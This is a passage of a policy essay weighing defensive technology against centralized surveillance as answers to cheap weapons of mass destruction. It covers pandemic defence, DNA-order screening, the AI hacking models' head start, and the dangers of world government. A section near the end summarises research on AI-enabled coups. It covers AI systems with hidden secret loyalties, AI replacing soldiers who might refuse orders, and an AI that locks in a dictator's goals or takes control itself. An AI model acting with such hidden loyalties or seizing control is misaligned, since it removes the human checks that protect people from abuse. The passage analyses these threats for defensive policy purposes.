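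The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that a ban on laser enrichment would mostly restrain companies that want cheap reactor fuel, not governments that want bombs. He is right to warn that rules can restrain the wrong people, but research by law-abiding companies could also help those governments.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defences that need no central controller. He introduced this idea, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) gives the "freedom tag" from the High-tech Panopticon as an example of what he wants to avoid.

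His main objection to central control is that central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He points out that governments funded research that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. The first example is weak because the origin of the virus is still in dispute. He also argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when it is hard, either people face a constant risk of catastrophe or somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently.

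Buterin would support one worldwide control, a "soft pause", if legal liability were not enough to make AI safe. It could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. Each signature would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour a friend or punish an enemy. But any one of them could halt the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, which is still a central power, though much narrower than a Panopticon.

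### Stopping a pandemic without finding the attacker

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 5 and protective measures prevent 85 per cent of transmission, R falls to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. To end an outbreak, measures must reduce transmission by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before the measures.

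| R without protection | Cut in transmission needed | R after an 85% cut | Total cases per person first infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | More than 80% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 10 | More than 90% | 1.5 | Keeps growing |
| 15 | More than 93% | 2.25 | Keeps growing |

In the second row, an attacker who infected 1,000 travellers would cause about 4,000 cases. That would still be a terrible attack, but one release could no longer reach billions of people. The harm would depend on how many people the attacker could infect directly, much as it does with a poison.

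Buterin imagines such a defence in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak. This could work if, for example, filtered air lowered R from 5 to 2 and the precautions fully protected the people who took them, because R would then fall to 0.8. But if the precautions only halved both those people's chance of catching the virus and their chance of passing it on, R would be 1.1 and the outbreak would continue.

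The most detailed programme of this kind is *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which the biologist Kevin Esvelt wrote in 2022 for GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva. Esvelt doubts that vaccines could arrive in time. Governments hoped to produce one within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans 100 days after scientists sequenced it. A skilled attacker might also design a virus to evade a known vaccine. Filters and protective clothing are harder to evade because they keep the virus out of the body.

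Esvelt's first line of defence is early detection. Every contagious agent carries genetic material, and every growing outbreak multiplies it. Laboratories could sequence all the genetic material in airport waste water and look for any fragment increasing exponentially, without knowing in advance what it was. This could reveal even an agent like HIV, which can spread for years before people fall ill. He estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner leaves one thirty-second as many cases to deal with. Unlike a freedom tag, an airport sewage sample doesn't record what any particular person is doing.

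The second is protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care. Esvelt puts these at roughly 10 per cent of Americans, or somewhat more on a broader definition. They would wear comfortable respirators that blow filtered air over the nose and mouth. He estimates a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 a person. If that means $300 per worker, a worldwide stockpile would cost about $350 billion, around a third of the Panopticon's cost for one year at $140 a head.

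The third is cleaner indoor air, which protects people even if they do not know an outbreak has begun. Esvelt favours better ventilation and far-ultraviolet light, which has wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres. This light kills germs in the air, but the outer layer of the skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells. By his figures, a dose of one or two millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of airborne germs. In 2022, two expert bodies set daily limits of 23 and 478 millijoules per square centimetre, and Esvelt wanted new safety studies to resolve the disagreement.

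Esvelt expected employers to pay for the lamps because common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker a year. But in 2022 the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. For an employer to break even with ten people in that space, the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of their illness. Esvelt hoped LEDs would be much cheaper, but their efficiency still had to rise at least fiftyfold.

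### What has happened since

Parts of this programme now exist on a small scale. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on where to look for a hidden outbreak and whether indoor air samples can reveal viruses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected waste water from arriving aircraft and swabs from volunteers at several airports. Sampling travellers is therefore practical, but sampling at a few airports falls far short of a global network that could recognize an unknown virus.

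The evidence on indoor air is less encouraging. Esvelt acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had tested how much far-ultraviolet light reduces transmission between people. In 2025, Shoubridge and colleagues published a trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian aged-care homes. The main analysis found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections. A secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12 per cent, far below the 80 per cent needed to stop spread when R is 5. Residents could also catch infections in places without lamps, so the trial doesn't show what lamps in every building would achieve.

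Poor countries would probably be the last to install such defences. An outbreak there could kill a great many people, even if richer countries kept R below 1 and each infected traveller caused only a few more cases. Suppose a virus infected 60 per cent of unprotected people and killed 30 per cent of those it infected. It would kill 18 per cent of the unprotected population, so deaths alone would reach Bostrom's threshold only if about five sixths of humanity were unprotected. Protecting just over a sixth could therefore keep deaths below the threshold, though an economic collapse might still cross it.

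### Screening DNA orders

Esvelt wants to delay attacks until these defences are ready, partly by not telling attackers which viruses to make. In 2022 he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simpler methods for assembling a virus, but he said that no publicly known virus was a credible candidate for starting a new pandemic. He therefore opposes identifying such viruses and publishing the results.

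Supporters of this research hope it will help prevent natural pandemics. Esvelt answers that pandemic-capable viruses in nature outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a century by at least a hundred to one, so a particular virus has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing one in that time. If identifying the virus created a 1 per cent chance of deliberate release each year, the expected number of releases over a century would be about one, roughly a hundred times the natural risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the annual chance of release, which is Esvelt's judgement rather than a measurement.

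Another way to delay attacks is to control access to synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen orders by checking both the sequence and the customer before sending anything. Bostrom suggests going further and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Either measure would monitor a step that many attackers need without monitoring most of the population.

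Screening has been largely voluntary, which is its main weakness. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders and are commonly estimated to hold about 80 per cent of the market. But Esvelt warns that non-members are easy to find and presumably do not screen. If 95 of 100 suppliers screened perfectly, only a small share of ordinary orders would go unscreened, but an attacker could still choose any of the other five suppliers. Hold-out countries pose the same problem on a larger scale.

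Governments have been moving towards compulsory screening, but unevenly. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The same year, the United States tied screening to federal research funding, which left private buyers uncovered, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create legal duties for suppliers if adopted. American senators introduced a bill on compulsory screening in early 2026, which would also need to be passed to take effect.

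A country with a large market can extend its rules abroad without a world authority. Esvelt recommends that each country require screening of every DNA order placed or fulfilled within its borders, so that foreign companies must screen orders if they want to sell there. He would also require synthesis machines to have built-in screening. These rules would not stop attackers who live in a country that hasn't adopted them and buy from a supplier there. They would also do little against insiders who already have access to dangerous organisms, as the sender of the anthrax letters apparently did.

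### How long defenders have

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in a 2025 essay that trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading is usually the wrong approach to misuse. As a capability gets cheaper, governments have to control more and more people to contain it. She favors using the period before the capability spreads, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

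The length of the buffer varies greatly. Esvelt cites an estimate that a typical advance in biotechnology takes about five years to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 years to reach high-school students. In hacking, open-weight AI models have trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months.

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it first to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the system's developers fixed it. In a single release of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, and Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99 per cent of those the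 model had found were still unfixed.

The lead was short. Kimi K3 matched one of the model's test results after about three months, and by October GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws revealed by published Firefox fixes. A fix can therefore start a second race, between attackers who use it to find the flaw and users who have yet to install it. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines received an update each month, about 3 per cent would still be exposed after five months, or 31 million out of a billion.

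OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. It began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026 and planned to open it to paying customers within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If freely downloadable models lag by the usual amount, one will match Astra between January and April 2027, so it is too early to say whether defenders will have had enough time.

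Both releases let private companies decide who could protect themselves first, which fits poorly with d/acc. All the large companies Anthropic named as partners were American. People elsewhere benefited when those companies fixed shared software, but a hospital with its own unusual software might get no help before attackers had similar tools.

### When more investment favours defence

Attackers and defenders will both use better tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army leaves most of a long border unguarded, so an invader with equally few soldiers can find a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

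As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
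| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

As both sides get better tools for finding flaws, the attacker becomes more dangerous until each side finds half of them, and less dangerous after that. On this view, the world might pass through a bad period that ends once defenders can find nearly all the flaws. But this depends on defenders repairing flaws promptly. If both sides found 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender repaired only half of those in time, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. New code also adds flaws.

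Defence against biological weapons may not improve in the same way as software security. A software company can send a repair to every user overnight, but a city would need much longer to replace its ventilation, and nobody can update the human body that way. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument offers a reason for hope in particular cases, but it doesn't establish that defence eventually wins against every weapon.

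### Drawing antidotes from the urn

Tabarrok uses Bostrom's urn metaphor to argue for faster progress. If the urn holds antidotes as well as black balls, a civilization that stops drawing may miss the technology that would have saved it. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. On that assumption, drawing more balls at once makes a danger and its antidote more likely to arrive together, and drawing faster shortens the wait if the antidote comes second.

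In the extreme case, the urn holds only one black ball and one antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, if devastation is immediate, whereas drawing both together is safe. Drawing balls together helps less when the urn holds more of them. With one black ball and one antidote among 100 balls, drawing ten at a time lowers the risk only from 50 to 45 per cent, and drawing 50 at a time lowers it to 25 per cent.

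Developing a defensive technology faster helps more if civilization can survive for a while without it. Suppose the defence arrives ten years after the danger, and devastation has a 5 per cent chance of happening in each of those years. The total risk is 40 per cent, and halving the wait cuts it to 23 per cent. But a defence protects nobody until people install it. Far-ultraviolet lamps, for example, already exist, but few buildings have them. If two of the ten years are research and eight are installation, doubling the speed of research lowers the risk only to 37 per cent.

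Ćirković would rather map possible technologies before anyone invents them. He compares this map to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who knows how a car's parts fit together and which tend to fail, without monitoring every part. Researchers could build the map by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and mathematical methods for weighing uncertain and conflicting criteria.

Critics could object that the most surprising technologies are the hardest to map because they have the weakest links to existing knowledge. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible, such as a flight from New York to Paris, so sceptics must prove that mapping cannot work. This is not very reassuring, since the same mistakes show how bad experts can be at predicting technology. If publishing a list of dangerous viruses helps attackers, publishing a good map of black balls would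 too, so someone would have to be trusted to keep it secret.

### Paying for protection

Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, because much of its benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. An employer who buys germicidal lamps also protects workers' families and everyone they meet, but has no financial reason to count those benefits. Nielsen says neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of making protection profitable. He suggests looking at taxes on technologies that harm others, including an "AI danger tax" modeled on a carbon tax. The AI tax would be hard to set, because the most serious harms have not happened yet.

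As a partial answer, Buterin later proposed making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories even if no customer asked them to. But a company worth $10 million can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could estimate the risk.

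Some attacks may have no affordable defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and he accepts that differential development cannot solve the problem if destruction keeps the advantage however far technology advances. Tabarrok disagrees because he expects a fully developed civilization to be stable, but this assumes that every danger has a defence, which is the point in dispute.

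Easy nukes would be especially hard to defend against, because no filter can stop a nuclear explosion. Tabarrok suggests stronger buildings, or living so far apart that each bomb would kill few people. Living that far apart would mean abandoning cities, as people do in Bostrom's optimistic version of the scenario.

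## The costs and dangers of centralized control

If some weapons have no affordable defence, an authority able to act everywhere may be the only general protection. Such an authority would have its own dangers, which Bostrom covers in one six-sentence paragraph without weighing them against the benefits.

In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson objected to this. Scholars have written a great deal about both the advantages and the problems of governance, so he thinks anyone who looks for unnoticed advantages should also look for unnoticed problems. Otherwise each new paper strengthens the case for more governance, whether or not that case is correct.

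### The harms on Bostrom's list

Better tools of social control could protect a despot from rebellion, but some of the harms Bostrom lists don't require a despot. An intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone, and people with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs could no longer hide among strangers. Others might become bland and guarded because everything they said would be recorded.

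There is some evidence for this last effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and almost none of the readers can have been terrorists.

Bostrom also hopes that less crime would make people trust each other more, but East Germany's experience suggests that surveillance reduces trust. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared counties that had more Stasi informers with those that had fewer. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. But the informers were often friends and colleagues, whose betrayal probably damages trust more than a camera does.

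The next harm is the loss of competition between states. North and South Korea began with the same culture and similar poverty, but South Koreans now have more than twenty times the income of North Koreans. If one government had ruled the whole peninsula since 1945, nobody could have made this comparison.

Bostrom's last major worry is that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never again be allowed to try an alternative. If every government had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ruining the territory it rules, one of 200 equally sized states would fail about every five years, ruining 0.5 per cent of humanity. A single world state with the same yearly risk would fail about once in a thousand years and ruin everybody. The expected harm is the same, but in the divided world the other 199 states could send help,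 take in refugees and avoid the same mistake.

The comparison reverses if one state's mistake, such as letting a sufficiently contagious pathogen escape, could ruin the whole world. The yearly risk of worldwide ruin would then be 0.1 per cent with one government and about 18 per cent with 200 independent ones. Fragmentation therefore protects people only against disasters that stay within borders.

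Hanson suggested a less familiar danger in another 2018 post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. A person can do something fatal in a passing mood, and he worries that a world making its decisions together could do the same. A divided world is less likely to share one mood. The idea is speculative, but it is the kind of new downside he wanted people to look for.

### Why a world tyranny might not end

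In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan examines how long a world tyranny might last. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives. The main ones of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or a matter of luck.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to total control. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), Caplan explains this by arguing that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let future leaders learn about the outside world to avoid falling dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralizes them. If the state isolates them instead, it may keep their loyalty but lose the competition.

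No foreign army could defeat a world state, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. Its future leaders would never see a richer and freer country. Its subjects would have nowhere to flee, whereas about 3 million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people also could not "vote with their feet" against ordinary bad policy if one government ruled everywhere.

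New technology could help a totalitarian regime manage succession. In passages quoted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that a regime could use accurate lie detectors to remove everyone who isn't a true believer. Genetic tests predict political attitudes poorly, so lie detectors are probably the more serious worry.

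Caplan's theory fits the cases he discusses, but there are only a few of them. North Korea doesn't fit it well, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power on twice despite having a much richer rival next door. Free neighbours evidently don't guarantee that a totalitarian state will soften. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib also pointed out that a world ruler would lose a favourite excuse for emergency powers, the foreign enemy. That is true, but a ruler can use supposed enemies at home as the excuse instead, as Stalin did.

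### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He admits that this involves guesswork (Econlib 2008). The estimate is his judgement after reviewing how earlier regimes arose and ended, and he did not calculate it from a model or data set.

His chapter also estimates that the probability falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. This 250-fold difference is far larger than the effect of any technology he considers. With cheap and accurate genetic screening, for example, his estimate is 3 per cent if parents control its use and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

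If those were the only two possibilities for the number of countries, his overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance that the world unites. But the number could also fall without reaching one, so his estimates imply a less exact figure.

A later article, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, roughly estimates the risk over the next century or so at less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes a 5 per cent chance that a dictator would succeed in locking in control if the technology allowed it and the dictator tried. The two overall estimates are closer than they look, because the earlier one, 5 per cent over a thousand years, is about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly.

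80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. That reason would not apply if a world authority already existed, so the estimate is a poor guide to how dangerous centralization would be.

### Ruling without loyal people

Even the worst dictators have needed soldiers to do the shooting and officials to keep records, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup held the nuclear briefcases, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

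In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents' computers or design weapons.

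Suppose a massacre can go ahead only if ten commanders all obey, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that it goes ahead is about 35 per cent. Replacing the commanders with machines that always obey would raise that chance to 100 per cent.

If the High-tech Panopticon employed 4 million human officers, a few of them might misuse what they learned about weapons, but millions could witness abuse and leak evidence of it or go on strike. Replacing the officers with software would reduce the risk of misuse by insiders, but it would also remove these witnesses.

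AI could also let a dictator's goals stay in force after his death. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the army and the surveillance system and instructs it to pursue the same goals forever. Error-correcting copies of the AI could stop those goals from drifting. This would require an AI that reliably kept the goals its maker intended, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. If the AI pursued other goals, the dictator might lose control to it, and everyone else might be no better off.

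Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. These safeguards rely on someone with the power to inspect and object. In a divided world, that could be a court, a rival company or a foreign government. A world state would have to create institutions within itself that could oppose it, and keep them in place.

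### Could control make catastrophe more likely?

Tabarrok, who argued for drawing antidotes from the urn faster, thinks a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. If he is right, such a state would reduce both safety and freedom, so there would be no trade-off between them.

His first reason is that states have done most of the killing in history. According to 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world government that killed the same share of its subjects would kill about 2 billion people, well over Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths for civilizational devastation.

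Tabarrok also argues that such a government must stay in power to do its job, and would therefore crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and suppress any invention that might create a rival. Suppressing inventions would stop research on protective technology as well as on weapons. The government itself would need the best weapons, and an AI able to watch everyone and send armed police. He regards that AI as a huge risk in itself.

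*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that a "Zero-Tolerance State" would be brittle because it would prepare for known dangers but adapt badly to new ones. One of its examples is COVID-19, when China suppressed early news of the outbreak and private companies in freer countries produced the mRNA vaccines. The suppression is a fair example and resembles the Soviet secrecy at Sverdlovsk, but the vaccines are a weaker one because governments financed much of the research and ordered doses in advance.

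These arguments show that an authority with the means to prevent disaster might not use them to do so, but not that it would do more harm than the people it stopped. The governments with the worst records were mostly insecure, at war or remaking society by force, and a world government might not be any of these. Tabarrok also assumes that the world authority would behave much like past totalitarian states. A body that could only inspect laboratories and stop wars would have fewer ways to do what he fears, and he accepts that more modest international controls on nuclear weapons have helped.

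### Fear as a route to power

Caplan finds it "particularly scary" that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade people to accept a world government that then becomes totalitarian. As 80,000 Hours summarizes his reasoning, fascism and communism both won followers by claiming that only great sacrifice and total control could save the world from a grave danger.

The investor Peter Thiel gives this worry a religious form. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and that people would accept a one-world state because it promised peace and safety. Douthat pointed out that such a ruler might like the products of Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, which works for armies and police forces.

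In *Existential Security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry ask whether existential security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". They draw on research into how governments use the language of security. When officials describe something as a threat to survival, they can more easily justify emergency measures and bypass normal politics. If all of humanity is under threat, somebody has to speak for humanity, and Hobson and Corry fear that this would strengthen those who already hold power.

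The UN's response to September 11 partly supports the worry that fear could lead to a world state. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council imposed counterterrorism duties on every state without defining terrorism. But 25 years later, those duties have not produced anything close to a world state, so fear doesn't lead to one automatically.

People who benefit from a fear may still be right about the danger. Szilard's warning that nuclear weapons were possible helped create a vast secret government programme, and the warning was correct. The political criticism is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who asks for emergency powers and to set a date when those powers expire, but it does little to show whether cheap weapons of mass destruction are coming.

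Readers also disagree about what Bostrom recommends. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field that studies existential risk for relying on a small group with unusual values. They described the vulnerable world paper as arguing for extreme surveillance and policing that an authoritarian state could take over. Some readers called this a misrepresentation, because Bostrom discusses the dangers himself and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them.

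Defenders of the criticism replied that what matters is how policymakers will read the paper. It appeared in a policy journal, and Bostrom put a list of policy implications on the first page. One is that a general defence against individuals with such weapons would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The list does not mention tyranny, though it also recommends narrower measures.

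Cremer and Kemp overstated Bostrom's position, since he described what a general defence would require without saying that the world should build it. But as their defenders point out, a busy official could read the first page of his paper and miss that distinction.

### Turnkey totalitarianism and Bostrom's replies

The risk that a government will abuse a standby surveillance system, Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism", grows with the number of governments that control it in turn. If a new government takes office every five years and each has a 1 per cent chance of abusing the system, the chance that at least one does so within a century is about 18 per cent.

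Abuse of a surveillance system is easier to reverse if each country has its own. With 200 such systems, some governments would almost certainly misuse theirs, but people elsewhere would still be free and could offer refuge or apply pressure. A single system under one authority would give fewer people the chance to misuse it, but if a tyrant ever took control, there would be no outsiders to help.

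Bostrom's first reply is that a careful system built in calm times may pre-empt a worse one built in a crisis. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such a crisis is. Suppose that a hasty system would lead to tyranny 30 per cent of the time and a careful one 5 per cent of the time. If nobody builds the careful system, the risk of tyranny is 30 per cent multiplied by the chance of a crisis that prompts a hasty one. Building the careful system therefore lowers the risk only if that chance is greater than one in six.

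This assumes that the careful system's safeguards would survive a crisis. If frightened leaders removed them half the time, making the system as dangerous as a hasty one, the reply would succeed only when the chance of a crisis exceeded about 29 per cent. The reply is therefore strongest for someone who already thinks a severe crisis is likely.

Second, he replies that even if the project did increase the risk of totalitarianism, the increase might be worth accepting to gain a general ability to stop individuals with weapons of mass destruction. He adds that other benefits should be weighed too, such as fewer ordinary wars, lower military spending and more trade. He doesn't say how large an increase would be acceptable.

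### Weighing the two risks

*Singleton*, a short essay on world government, describes the same trade-off. A single government would reduce most of the largest risks, but it could become a stable tyranny, which is itself one of those risks.

Let D be the badness of devastation and T the badness of a lasting tyranny. Suppose that central control would cut the risk of devastation over the next century from 10 to 2 per cent and raise the risk of a lasting tyranny from 1 to 10 per cent. It would then prevent an expected loss of 0.08 × D and create an expected loss of 0.09 × T. Leaving aside all other costs and benefits, it pays only if

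T / D < 0.08 / 0.09 ≈ 0.89

so the tyranny would have to be less than about 0.89 times as bad as the devastation. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Risk of devastation | Risk of lasting tyranny | Control pays if T/D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10% to 2% | 1% to 10% | 0.89 |
| Safeguards work well | 10% to 2% | 1% to 3% | 4 |
| The authority causes some disasters itself | 10% to 5% | 1% to 10% | 0.56 |
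| Defences and targeted controls already exist | 4% to 2% | 1% to 10% | 0.22 |
| Caplan's estimates, spread evenly over ten centuries | 10% to 2% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 2.8 |

The fourth row matters because central control should be compared with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If DNA screening, cleaner air and repaired software could reduce the risk to 4 per cent on their own, central control would add only the reduction below that level. The last row is surprising because Caplan is one of the sharpest critics of world government. His figures look less alarming when expressed per century, but the tyranny he has in mind would last at least ten centuries.

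T depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. Devastation at Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.2 billion people, and if each of them lost 40 years, the total loss would be 48 billion years of life. A thousand-year tyranny over 8 billion people would cover 8 trillion years of life, so it would do 0.89 times as much harm as the devastation if it made each year about half a per cent worse. A 50-year tyranny would have to make each year about 11 per cent worse to do the same harm.

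This leaves out the hardship of the survivors and the chance that devastation would lead to extinction. If extinction were likely, D would include everyone who might otherwise have lived later and could easily exceed T. But a permanent tyranny could also deprive the future of most of its value. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an enforced dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if the dystopia eventually ends.

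Nobody can defend most of these inputs to within a factor of ten. The risk of devastation without centralized control depends on how many people will be able to make future weapons and how many would use them, and no one has measured either for weapons that don't exist. The risk that would remain with centralized control depends on an interception rate that no police force has demonstrated. The evidence on the risk of tyranny consists of a handful of twentieth-century regimes, none of which ruled the world, and two published guesses. T/D is partly a moral judgement, so two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about it.

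The direction of some effects is easier to defend than their size. There is fair evidence that foreign rivals, refuges and disobedient officials have shortened or softened tyrannies, and a world state with AI police would have none of them. Reversible control is also less dangerous than irreversible control, because any resulting tyranny would be shorter. A system that several independent governments must renew every few years therefore has a smaller T than a permanent one, though a government that refused to renew it could reopen the gap in coverage it was meant to close.
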